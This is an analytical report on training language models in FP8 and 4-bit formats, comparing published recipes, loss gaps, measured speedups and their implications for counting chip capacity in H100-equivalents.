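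*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) treats the complexity of this recipe as evidence against earlier FP8 methods. It argues that DeepSeek would not have had to write special software if those methods had been stable enough to save money. Such instability probably explains why so few developers had published FP8 runs by then. But simpler methods have also worked. Mishra and colleagues note that Nvidia trained its Nemotron-H models with one scale factor per table, and that Meta used FP8 for the Llama 4 family. Both companies kept some layers in higher precision.

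### Quality in later recipes

Nvidia ran the longest comparisons. For *Nemotron-H* (2025), it trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 15 trillion tokens, one in FP8 and one in BF16. The FP8 model scored as well or better on every group of tests, although Nvidia's FP8 runs typically had a slightly higher loss, and the gap widened in the last quarter of training. Nvidia also warned that results from models with fewer than 8 billion parameters did not hold for larger ones, which is a reason for caution about many of the open recipes.

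Mishra and colleagues, also at Nvidia, did a training run of the same size to test MXFP8. They used Hopper GPUs, which don't support the format, and converted numbers to MXFP8 and back to BF16 before each multiplication. This tests the effect of rounding but not the format's speed.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a failed attempt to train in FP8. The developers switched Apertus, an open multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, from BF16 to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. The loss rose slightly at once, stayed stable for 300 billion tokens and then rose much further, so they went back to BF16. The attempt may have failed because they used one scale factor per table and put all the linear layers into FP8, whereas Nvidia kept some layers in higher precision. In separate work, they later trained more stably in FP8 by changing the order of the normalisation steps, which reduced the outliers.

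The failure also suggests that short tests can mislead. In *INFIR2*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained existing models for another 160 billion tokens and found almost identical losses in FP8 and BF16. On four reasoning tests, their 1.5-billion-parameter FP8 model scored within a point of the BF16 version on three and 2.5 points lower on the fourth. However, the Apertus run had also shown no problems after 160 billion tokens.

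The table collects the comparisons. A dash means that the comparison gave no measured gain in speed.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens in FP8 | Quality relative to BF16 | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 230 billion | 0.9 trillion | loss within 0.25% | – |
| *Nemotron-H* | 8 billion | 15 trillion | test scores equal or better | – |
| Mishra and colleagues | 8 billion | 15 trillion | perplexity (a measure of prediction error) within 0.5% | – |
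| *Apertus* | 8 billion | 0.3 trillion | loss rose, abandoned | 26% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 and 7 billion | 0.16 trillion | most scores within 1–2 points | up to 19% |
| *Every Activation Boosted* | 1 trillion | 0.9 trillion | loss within 0.25%, about 0.1% on average | about 15% |
| Luo and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 20 per parameter | loss higher by 0.003–0.004 | 36% |

On this evidence, a careful FP8 recipe reduces model quality very little. Luo and colleagues estimate that an FP8 run reaches the loss a BF16 run would reach with 98% as much compute, which lowers their speed gain from 36% to 34%.

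### Measured speed

None of the measured gains comes close to the doubling in the chips' ratings. FP8 covers only part of the work, 72% of the operations in Puro-2B. Even if those operations ran twice as fast, the whole run would be only 1.56 times as fast.

Converting the numbers to FP8 also takes time. DeepSeek explains that a Hopper GPU reads the BF16 activations from memory, converts them, writes the FP8 versions back and then reads them again for the multiplication. Luo and colleagues found that waiting for memory takes up a larger share of the time in FP8 multiplications than in BF16 ones, especially in a small model, because the arithmetic finishes sooner.

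Luo and colleagues nevertheless gained speed from FP8 when they trained on RTX 5090s, which Nvidia rates at 209.5 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 419 in FP8. With 24 GPUs, they got 238 teraFLOP/s from each, more than the chip's theoretical peak in BF16. With 96 GPUs, the speed fell to 192 teraFLOP/s per GPU because the chips spent more time exchanging gradients.

For the largest model in the table, the trillion-parameter Ling-1T, other engineering improvements raised utilisation more than the number format did. Its developers trained it on 2,016 Hopper GPUs. FP8 raised utilisation by about 15% compared with BF16. With FP8 already in use, better scheduling, communication and memory management raised utilisation from 16.9% to 31.4%, a gain of 86%.

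### How many developers train in 8 bits

The main statistical evidence is still a May 2025 Epoch AI study, which projected that FP8 could be the standard by around 2028. The projection follows the pattern of FP16 and BF16, which each reached about half of new models around three years after their introduction and became the default within five. The date depends on the starting point. Five years from the H100's launch in 2022 would be 2027, and five years from DeepSeek-V3 would be the end of 2029.

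The format labels seem reliable. Epoch used a language model to read technical reports and code, then checked 194 of the results by hand and found 8 mistakes. A larger set, with 570 identified formats among more than 1,500 models, showed very similar trends. The bigger problem is that the format is unknown for about two-thirds of the notable models, including many recent high-profile ones, so the study probably understates the use of FP8 in frontier models.

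It also counts models, but estimates of the chip stock concern computing power. Suppose nine developers each use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model in BF16, and one other developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model in FP8. FP8 then accounts for 10% of the models and 85% of the training compute.

Epoch AI's case for counting chips at 8-bit precision assumes that the major AI labs now widely train models in 8-bit formats. Epoch AI links only to its own work on number formats to support this, so the claim needs other evidence.

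A fair amount of training uses 8-bit arithmetic. Developers with large budgets used FP8 to train DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron-H, Llama 4 and Ling-1T. Meta's run for Llama 4 Behemoth, at roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was about 16 times as large as DeepSeek's. The Italian company iGenius used FP8 to continue training a 355-billion-parameter model, with BF16 for sensitive layers. Nvidia's standard training software supports several FP8 recipes, so developers no longer have to write their own.

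This evidence is only indirect for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies have the engineers to make FP8 work and a strong financial reason to try, since even a 15% gain is worth a great deal on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But Wang and colleagues still called BF16 the "current de facto standard" for large-scale training in 2025, and Pilz and colleagues could not tell when 8-bit training had become widespread, because developers usually do not report their precision. Most of the largest new runs probably use FP8, but the published evidence is too limited to give a percentage.

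### The hidden gain of older chips

If developers have moved from BF16 to FP8, their existing H100s now train faster than they did in 2023. Epoch AI thinks that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service, so the gain applies to working hardware. An H100-equivalent count cannot register it. An H100 counts as 1 whatever format its owner uses, and the training capacity of a fleet is:

training capacity = H100e × training speed per H100

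The count depends only on the first term. The table applies this to a fleet of a million H100s, assuming that the chips reach 40% of their rated speed in BF16 and that FP8 makes training 15% to 36% faster, the range in the recipes above. The 36% figure comes from the RTX 5090 and may be too high for H100s.

| Measure | Training in BF16 | Training in FP8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 1 million | 1 million | none |
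| Rated speed at that precision (FLOP/s) | 9.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²¹ | doubled |
| Speed in training (FLOP/s) | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.6–5.4 × 10²⁰ | up 15–36% |
| Work in a 90-day run (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.5–4.2 × 10²⁷ | up 15–36% |

The fleet has progressed more than its count in H100e shows but less than its rated speed suggests. To know how much training the fleet can do, an analyst needs a measured speed for each period.

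Epoch estimates that Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million Hoppers by October 2025. The same gain across all of them would be equivalent to adding 0.6 to 1.5 million H100s training in BF16. That is an upper limit, because many of those chips run finished models instead of training new ones, and some owners had used FP8 from the start.

Chips older than the H100 get no speedup from 8-bit training. The A100's 8-bit units handle only integers, and Nvidia explains that integer formats are poorly suited to the extreme range of values in gradients. A developer with A100s therefore stays with 16-bit training. The 8-bit rule still uses the A100's integer speed to count it as 0.32 H100e. That ratio was fair when both chips trained in BF16, but an A100 is equivalent to only 0.23 to 0.27 of an H100 that trains 15% to 36% faster in FP8.

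Switching training to FP8 adds much less to the growth of computing capacity than chip sales do. Epoch estimated that the world's computing capacity grew 3.3 times a year from 2022. If all training had moved from BF16 to FP8 over three years, the switch would have added 5% to 11% a year, so training capacity would have grown 3.5 to 3.7 times a year. H100s can't repeat this gain, because they have no 4-bit mode.

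## Training models in 4-bit arithmetic

Blackwell GPUs are rated two to three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. An 8-bit count of the chip stock would understate its training capacity if developers could train at the 4-bit ratings. But training in 4 bits somewhat reduces model quality or requires extra operations to compensate, and training runs achieve only part of the rated speed.

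### Why training is harder than inference

A company can convert a finished model to 4 bits by rounding its parameters once, then test the result. In 4-bit training, the software rounds parameters, activations and gradients at every step, and each step builds on the last. *Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that rounding all three to 4 bits often makes training diverge.

One problem with FP4 is its narrow range. Its smallest value above zero is 0.5 and its largest is 6, so after scaling, any number smaller than 1/24 of the largest in its group rounds to zero. In FP8, the threshold is about 1/459,000. Gradients vary widely in size, so FP4 loses many of the small ones.

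The other problem is bias, meaning rounding errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 tokens each contribute a scaled gradient of 0.2 to the same parameter. Rounding to the nearest FP4 value turns each 0.2 into 0, so the total is 0 instead of 200. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* explained that backward passes tolerate random errors fairly well because they average over many tokens, but they are very sensitive to bias. Inference has no backward pass, so it avoids this problem.

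### MXFP4 and NVFP4

Blackwell supports two 4-bit formats with block scaling. Both store each number in FP4 and differ only in how they scale it.

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale factor of each block | 8 bits, powers of two only | 8 bits, E4M3 |
| Scale factor of the whole table | none | FP32 |
| Bits per number | (32 × 4 + 8) / 32 = 4.25 | (16 × 4 + 8) / 16 = 4.5 |

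NVFP4 needs an extra scale factor for the whole table because E4M3 covers a much narrower range than powers of two. The software has to read the table once to find this factor before converting anything.

A block of four numbers, 3.3, −1.7, 0.9 and 0.2, shows the difference between MXFP4 and NVFP4. Real blocks are longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The ideal scale factor is 3.3 / 6 = 0.55, because dividing by it turns the largest number into 6. MXFP4 has to round 0.55 up to a power of two, which gives 1. If the scale factor for the whole table is 1, NVFP4 can use 0.5625, the nearest E4M3 value.

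| Original | Divided by 1 | MXFP4 result | Divided by 0.5625 | NVFP4 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3.3, stored as 3 | 3 | 5.87, stored as 6 | 3.375 |
| −1.7 | −1.7, stored as −1.5 | −1.5 | −3.02, stored as −3 | −1.6875 |
| 0.9 | 0.9, stored as 1 | 1 | 1.6, stored as 1.5 | 0.84375 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, stored as 0 | 0 | 0.36, stored as 0.5 | 0.28125 |

MXFP4 stores the first three numbers with errors of 9% to 12%, and NVFP4 stores them with errors of 1% to 6%. MXFP4 rounds the last number to zero, and NVFP4 stores it with a large error. This block is close to the worst case for MXFP4, because its largest number is only just above 3 and the FP4 values 4 and 6 go unused.

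### Nvidia's recipe

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines four techniques. One is stochastic rounding, which removes the bias in the gradients. The chip rounds each number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that the result is right on average. A gradient of 0.2 lies between 0 and 0.5, so it has a 40% chance of becoming 0.5 and a 60% chance of becoming 0. The 1,000 gradients in the example above would then usually add up to within about 8 of 200.

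Nvidia uses stochastic rounding only for gradients. It produces larger individual errors than rounding to the nearest value. A 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged when Nvidia applied stochastic rounding to activations or parameters.

Outliers call for a different technique, the random Hadamard transform, which mixes large and small numbers together before rounding. In its simplest form, it replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference, both divided by √2. Suppose the chip has to multiply the pair (10, 2) by the pair (1, 3):

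10 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 16

The transform turns the pairs into (12, 8) and (4, −2), before the division by √2. Multiplying them gives the same answer:

(12 × 4 − 8 × 2) / 2 = 16

The transform reduces the ratio of the larger number to the smaller from 5 to 1.5, so the two fit more easily into a narrow format. Nvidia mixes 16 numbers at a time, after flipping some of their signs at random in case the outliers form a regular pattern that would survive the mixing. It uses the transform only for the multiplication that calculates how to change the parameters. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, transforming the inputs to the other two multiplications made the results worse.

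Two-dimensional scaling gives each parameter the same rounded value in the forward and backward passes. The backward pass reads the table of parameters in the other direction, so with ordinary blocks a parameter belongs to a different block in each pass and can round to a different value. For example, 0.9 becomes 0.84 in a block whose largest number is 3.3, as above, but 1 in a block whose largest is 6. The backward pass would then compute gradients for a slightly different model. Nvidia avoids this with square blocks of 16 × 16 parameters, similar to the larger square blocks DeepSeek uses in FP8.

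Some layers stay in higher precision. Training diverged when Nvidia put every linear layer in FP4, and the last few layers were the most sensitive. In its 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia kept the linear layers in the first two and last eight of 62 blocks in BF16, or 16% of all linear layers. Training also stayed stable in a test with only the last four blocks in BF16, so this choice was cautious. Attention, embeddings and normalisation also stayed in BF16 or FP32.

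Nvidia tested each technique by removing it from the 12-billion-parameter run after 3.4 trillion tokens, and removing any of the scaling, rounding or transform steps made the loss worse. Some details of these steps, such as randomly flipping signs, helped the 12-billion-parameter model but made no difference in the 1.2-billion-parameter model. Results from small models are therefore weak evidence about which 4-bit recipes will work in large ones.

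### Results compared with FP8

Nvidia trained the 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and FP8. The 4-bit model's validation loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run, but the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% at the end, as Nvidia reduced the learning rate (the size of each parameter update). The benchmark averages were close:

| Benchmarks | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
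| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

The only drop of more than one point in the table is the 4.8% drop in code, which may be noise. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained the same 4-bit model three times and found that code scores varied by about 6% between runs. This noise could also easily hide a small real loss of quality on these benchmarks.

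Higher precision near the end of training can close most of the loss gap. When Nvidia switched the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of the run, the gap fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. The switch affected only about 6% of the run's computation. Even if those operations took six times as long as in FP4, as the GB300's ratings imply, and the rest ran in FP4, the run would take only about 30% longer than one entirely in FP4 (0.94 + 0.06 × 6 = 1.30).

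It is less clear that closing the gap is worthwhile. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia tried something similar with a later model. Switching to 8 bits after 19 trillion tokens improved the loss but brought no lasting gain on any benchmark, so Nvidia trained the final model in NVFP4 throughout.

### Rival recipes

Researchers had trained models in FP4 before Nvidia's long run, but on much less data. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) found that models of up to 13 billion parameters were about as accurate as BF16 versions after training on 100 billion tokens. A month after Nvidia published its results, *TetraJet-v2* (2025) still trained models of only 70 to 370 million parameters, on up to 212 billion tokens.

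Later methods mostly try to reduce rounding error without bringing back bias. Cook and colleagues reduce the error that arises because FP4 has no value between 4 and 6. In a block containing 6 and 5, the 5 has to be rounded to 4 or 6, an error of 20%. Scaling the block so that its largest number becomes 4 turns the 5 into 3.33, which FP4 stores as 3. This converts back to 4.5, an error of 10%. Their method chooses between the two scale factors for each block.

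*Quartet II* (2026) replaces stochastic rounding with random rotations and a small correction to each block's scale factor. The rotations work like the Hadamard transform above. The gradients are still right on average, but the individual errors are smaller. The paper also goes back to one-dimensional blocks for the parameters, which are more accurate but lose the consistency between the forward and backward passes that Nvidia wanted.

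Agrusa and colleagues, who include developers of both Nvidia's recipe and *Quartet II*, compared these ideas under the same conditions. Their combined recipe, Mosaic, uses one-dimensional blocks, the *Quartet II* method for gradients, and Cook and colleagues' scaling for everything else. After 1 trillion tokens, training loss with Mosaic was just under 1.2% higher than with BF16 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and just under 0.81% higher for one with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. With Nvidia's original recipe, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger. These differences are several times the variation in loss between repeated runs, which was at most 0.06%.

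Even Mosaic needs some layers in higher precision. With every linear layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. Earlier work had found that a similar recipe could work without higher-precision layers, but only in small models and short runs. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first.

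*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) points to the same conclusion about the last layers. Its method for handling outliers reduced the loss gap with BF16 from 0.94% to 0.59%. The gap rose to 0.66% without stochastic rounding, 0.73% without the Hadamard transform, and 0.91% without higher precision in the last four layers.

### The largest 4-bit runs

The largest 4-bit training run fully described by late 2026 is the one in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Nvidia trained the model, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. By the usual rule, this took 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is nine times as much as the 12-billion-parameter run, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3, and about an eighth of the estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth.

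Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 79.1% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 63% to 69% for four other large open models. This shows that developers can train a competitive model in 4-bit arithmetic. It doesn't rule out a loss in performance from the lower precision, because better data or a better design could have made up for it.

Training a second copy in BF16 for comparison would have been very expensive, so Nvidia took the 4-bit model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched it to BF16 and continued training for another 74 billion tokens. The gap in loss between the 4-bit model and these BF16 continuations averaged less than 0.4%. This probably understates how much 4-bit training raised the loss, because a short period in BF16 cannot make up for everything the model failed to learn during trillions of tokens in 4 bits.

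The run also diverged twice. The first divergence came at about 8 trillion tokens, after Nvidia had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to speed up communication. Some contributions were too small to register in BF16, and going back to FP32 solved the problem. Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not directly responsible, although earlier 4-bit training might have contributed to the state the model was in by then. Nvidia went back to 15 trillion tokens, began reducing the learning rate early and ended the run at 20 trillion.

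Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, trained a model with more parameters but used 4-bit arithmetic for less of the work. According to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the model has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The company used NVFP4 only for the forward pass of the expert layers and MXFP8 for the backward passes, which made pretraining 8% faster than using MXFP8 throughout. The forward pass is about a third of the work, so pretraining would have been only 29% faster even if the whole forward pass had run three times as fast, which is the GB300's rated speedup for 4-bit over 8-bit arithmetic.

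Smaller developers have also adopted Nvidia's recipe. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and then in BF16 for a final stage. The NVFP4 stage ran about 20% faster than it would have in BF16, a speedup no larger than other developers have gained from FP8.

### Scaling laws for precision

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In the standard form, which *QuEST* (2025) attributes to Hoffmann and colleagues, it is:

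L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added precision to the law. They proposed that a model trained with fewer bits behaves like a smaller model trained at full precision. For the parameters alone, their formula is:

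N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

N_eff is the effective number of parameters, P is the number of bits per parameter, and γ is a fitted constant for how sensitive the model is to precision. N_eff replaces N in the scaling law. Using fewer bits for activations reduces N_eff further in the same way.

If γ is 2.5, for example, a model keeps 99.8% of its effective parameters at 16 bits, 95.9% at 8 bits and 79.8% at 4 bits. To match the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model trained in 8 bits, a 4-bit model needs 10 × 0.959 / 0.798 = 12 billion parameters. If both train on 1 trillion tokens, the compute rises from 6 × 10²² to 7.2 × 10²² FLOP. At this value of γ, it therefore takes 1.20 operations in 4-bit arithmetic to do the training work of one 8-bit operation, and 1.25 to do that of one 16-bit operation.

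*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the earlier formula's predictions differed significantly from the results of real low-precision runs. It replaced the single number of bits with separate terms for exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size. Block size matters here because MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use FP4 values but group them into blocks of different sizes. Unlike the earlier work, the paper also found that, at low precision, training on more data eventually makes a model worse.

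*QuEST* (2025) drops the formula for N_eff and measures a separate multiplier for each precision. With its improved training method, 4 bits gave a better trade-off than any higher precision. That result covers parameters and activations, however, and the hardest part of 4-bit training is the gradients. *Quartet* (2025) deals with those too, for MXFP4. As Agrusa and colleagues summarise it, errors in the forward pass make the parameters less effective, while bias in the backward pass makes the data less effective. In simplified form:

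L = A / (N × eff_N)^α + B / (D × eff_D)^β + E

If 4-bit training makes the parameters 80% as effective and the data 90% as effective, the two factors multiply, so matching full precision takes 1 / (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.39 times as much compute.

Research in 2026 has refined these laws but has not settled the numbers. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) kept a formula in which extra bits bring diminishing gains, but included the scale factors in the bit count, so NVFP4 would be 4.5 bits. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) began to derive such laws mathematically for a much simpler kind of model, and noted that knowledge of low-precision scaling still comes mostly from experiments.

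### An exchange rate between operations

Nvidia's comparison of its two 4-bit formats gives a measured price for lost precision. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in each format. The loss was about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and about 2.5% above it with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to catch up with the NVFP4 model, so reducing the loss by one percentage point took about 1.36 times as much compute. If every further point costs the same, the exchange rate is:

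4-bit operations per higher-precision operation = 1.36^g

Here g is the loss gap in percentage points. The table applies this to the runs above.

| Run | Compared with | Loss gap | 4-bit operations per higher-precision operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4, 8 billion parameters | BF16 | 2.5% | 2.16 |
| NVFP4, 12 billion parameters | FP8 | 1.5% | 1.59 |
| Mosaic, 8 billion parameters | BF16 | 1.2% | 1.45 |
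| Mosaic, 30 billion parameters | BF16 | 0.81% | 1.28 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | BF16 | 0.4% | 1.13 |

With NVFP4, it therefore takes roughly 1.1 to 1.6 operations at 4 bits to do the training work of one operation at 8 or 16 bits. If an FP8 operation does 98% of the training work of a BF16 one, as Luo and colleagues estimated, the ratios for 8 and 16 bits differ by only 2%.

MXFP4 performs much worse than NVFP4. A GB200 is rated twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, but this MXFP4 recipe needs slightly more than twice as many operations as FP8 training. Training would therefore be slower than in FP8 even if the chip reached its full rated speed. Nvidia gives the same rating for MXFP4 and NVFP4, so the rating alone is not enough to tell whether 4-bit training is worthwhile.

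The number of extra operations needed could be higher or lower than these rates imply. The figure of 1.36 comes from one model and a fairly short run. Extra tokens help less the longer a model has trained, so the rate probably understates the extra operations needed for runs of 10 or 20 trillion tokens. But the Nemotron 3 Super test suggests that part of the loss gap has no effect on benchmarks, and a developer who ignored that part would need fewer extra operations. All the rates also assume that some layers stay in higher precision. More operations would not fix an 8-billion-parameter model that diverges with every layer in 4 bits.

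### Are 4-bit ratings real training capacity?

The best evidence for 4-bit training is Nemotron 3 Ultra, which shows that it works for a large model and trillions of tokens. Recipes are also improving. Mosaic reduced the loss gap within about a year of Nvidia's original recipe, and Nvidia's standard tools now include the necessary software.

Speed tests are less favourable. In tests of Llama models, Nvidia used NVFP4 only for the feed-forward layers, which account for most of the computation, and compared the speed with that of FP8 on the same chips. The last two columns divide the measured gain by exchange rates of 1.13 and 1.59 to allow for the extra operations.

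| Model and chip | FP8 speed per GPU (teraFLOP/s) | NVFP4 speed per GPU (teraFLOP/s) | Rated gain | Measured gain | Net gain at 1.13 | Net gain at 1.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, GB200 | 1,497 | 2,017 | 2 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| 8 billion parameters, GB300 | 1,759 | 2,301 | 3 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 405 billion parameters, GB200 | 1,557 | 2,241 | 2 | 1.44 | 1.27 | 0.91 |
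| 405 billion parameters, GB300 | 2,103 | 3,633 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 1.09 |

With the less favourable exchange rate, 4-bit training is slower than FP8 in three of the four cases. Larger models gain more because matrix multiplication takes up more of their training time. *Quartet II* found the same pattern relative to BF16, with the speedup rising from 1.48 times at 3.3 billion parameters to 1.68 times at 11 billion.

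The layers kept in higher precision limit these gains. If 16% of the operations stay in BF16 and the rest run six times as fast, which is the GB300's rated speedup, the whole run is only 1 / (0.16 + 0.84 / 6) = 3.3 times as fast as in BF16. A faster 4-bit mode on a future chip would help little unless developers also found a way to run those layers in fewer bits.

Nvidia says that its speed gains come with no measurable loss of accuracy, but its test was short. Nvidia compared the training losses of the 8-billion-parameter model over 10,000 steps and found an average gap of 0.026 on a loss of about 3.9, or 0.7%. At the speed test's batch size, 10,000 steps would be only 1.3 billion tokens, whereas Agrusa and colleagues needed 150 billion before their results became reliable.

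Two long training runs of the same large model on the same data, one in NVFP4 and one in FP8, could largely settle the question if they were compared after equal time on identical chips. Nvidia's published tests each cover only part of this. Its 12-billion-parameter comparison ran for 10 trillion tokens but was not designed to measure speed, and its speed tests lasted 50 steps. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in 4-bit training, so other companies' choices are informative too. Thinking Machines Lab chose 8 bits for the backward passes even though it trained on GB300s, the chips with the largest rated gain from FP4.

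For now, 4-bit ratings greatly overstate training capacity, while 8-bit ratings may slightly understate it. A million GB300s count as 7.6 million H100e by their dense 4-bit rating and as 2.5 million by their 8-bit rating. Multiplying the 8-bit figure by the net gains for the 405-billion-parameter model gives about 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e for a developer who trains very large models in NVFP4.

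## From rated speed to training runs and inference

A GB200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents because Nvidia rates it 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. It is certain to do 2.5 times as much work only if the job consists entirely of that arithmetic. Training also involves moving data and other work that speeds up more slowly than arithmetic, so a higher rating usually overstates the gain in training speed. Inference depends more on memory, and the newest chips are much better at it than their ratings suggest.

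### How much of a training step speeds up

When a developer moves to fewer bits, only the low-precision matrix multiplications get faster. Attention, normalisation, the optimizer's update and the waiting for data take about as long as before. If the low-precision multiplications take up a fraction f of the time and become k times as fast, the whole step speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

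Suppose a step takes 10 seconds, 7 of them for low-precision multiplication, so f is 0.7. Doubling the multiplication speed cuts those 7 seconds to 3.5 and the step to 6.5, a speed-up of 1.5. Doubling it again (k = 4) cuts them to 1.75 seconds and the step to 4.75, a speed-up of 2.1. Even infinitely fast multiplication would leave 3 seconds, so the speed-up cannot exceed about 3.3.

Lower precision can speed up arithmetic more than it reduces communication between chips. In DeepSeek-V3's training, a round trip to the experts on other GPUs took 24 bits per number (8 out and 16 back) instead of 32, so this traffic fell by a quarter, while the rated time for the arithmetic halved. Some traffic cannot safely be reduced at all. In Nvidia's largest 4-bit run, for example, the output layer's gradients had to stay in FP32.

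New chips also speed up the rest of the step, but by less. At the historical rates, arithmetic becomes 3.3 times as fast in four years, and memory twice as fast. If the other 3 seconds in the example improve only as fast as memory, the step becomes 2.8 times as fast, and multiplication then takes up 58% of it instead of 70%. Doubling multiplication speed again would make the step 1.4 times as fast, instead of 1.5 times.

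Solving the formula for f gives the value that a measured gain implies. The table lists these values for some of the 8-bit and 4-bit training tests described in the previous two sections.

| Test | Change of format | Rated gain (k) | Measured gain | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-1T, Hopper | BF16 to FP8 | 2 | 1.15 | 26% |
| Luo and colleagues, RTX 5090 | BF16 to FP8 | 2 | 1.36 | 53% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, GB200 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2 | 1.35 | 52% |
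| Llama, 8 billion parameters, GB300 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 3 | 1.31 | 35% |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters, GB200 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2 | 1.44 | 61% |
| Llama, 405 billion parameters, GB300 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 3 | 1.73 | 63% |

These values are lower than the share of operations in the smaller format because the time spent converting numbers reduces the speed-up. Luo and colleagues ran 72% of their operations in FP8 but got the speed-up that the formula gives for 53%.

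The formula works well for the large Llama model. Using only the GB200 result, it predicts a gain of 1.69 on the GB300, close to the 1.73 Nvidia measured. It overestimates the gain for the small model, predicting 1.52 when Nvidia measured 1.31. Small matrices probably leave the GB300's faster 4-bit units idle while data loads.

### Utilisation against each rating

Developers seldom publish the speed of large training runs, but readers can often calculate it. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for V3's pretraining. Dividing the run's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that time gives about 343 teraFLOP/s per H800. The table compares this speed with those from Nvidia's tests of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, each relative to the chip's dense ratings.

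| Run | Chip and format | Speed per GPU (teraFLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit rating | Share of 8-bit rating | Share of 4-bit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800, FP8 | 343 | 35% | 17% | none |
| Llama | GB200, FP8 | 1,557 | 62% | 31% | 16% |
| Llama | GB200, NVFP4 | 2,241 | 90% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama | GB300, FP8 | 2,103 | 84% | 42% | 14% |
| Llama | GB300, NVFP4 | 3,633 | 145% | 73% | 24% |

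Most published utilisation figures belong in the 16-bit column, including the Beam model's 21% and Hu's 86% for a 4-bit run. Hu's figure is close to the 90% figure for the GB200 in NVFP4.

Utilisation, measured against the rating for the format in use, is lower for formats with fewer bits. It drops from 31% to 22% on the GB200 and from 42% to 24% on the GB300, as expected from the formula. An analyst who applied the GB300's 42% to its 4-bit rating would expect 6,300 teraFLOP/s, 1.7 times what Nvidia measured.

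The Llama tests were also short, and Nvidia ran them to show its chips at their best. DeepSeek's figure is an average over a run of almost two months on 2,048 GPUs.

### DeepSeek-V3 on three generations of chips

Training the same model on different chips is a direct test of the H100-equivalent. *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* (Mujtaba, 2026) reprints Nvidia's measurements for DeepSeek-V3, with the record set on 256 GPUs. DeepSeek's run provides a figure for the Hopper generation because it used H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links between chips.

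| Chip | Speed per GPU (teraFLOP/s) | Gain over the H800 | Gain under the 8-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 343 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GB200 | 606 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GB300, November 2025 | 1,088 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| GB300, June 2026 | 1,648 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The GB200 and GB300 have the same 8-bit and 16-bit ratings, which predict a speedup of 2.5 times, but the GB200 falls short of that and the GB300 greatly exceeds it. Better software alone made the GB300 1.5 times as fast between November and June, so much of the difference between the chips is not due to hardware.

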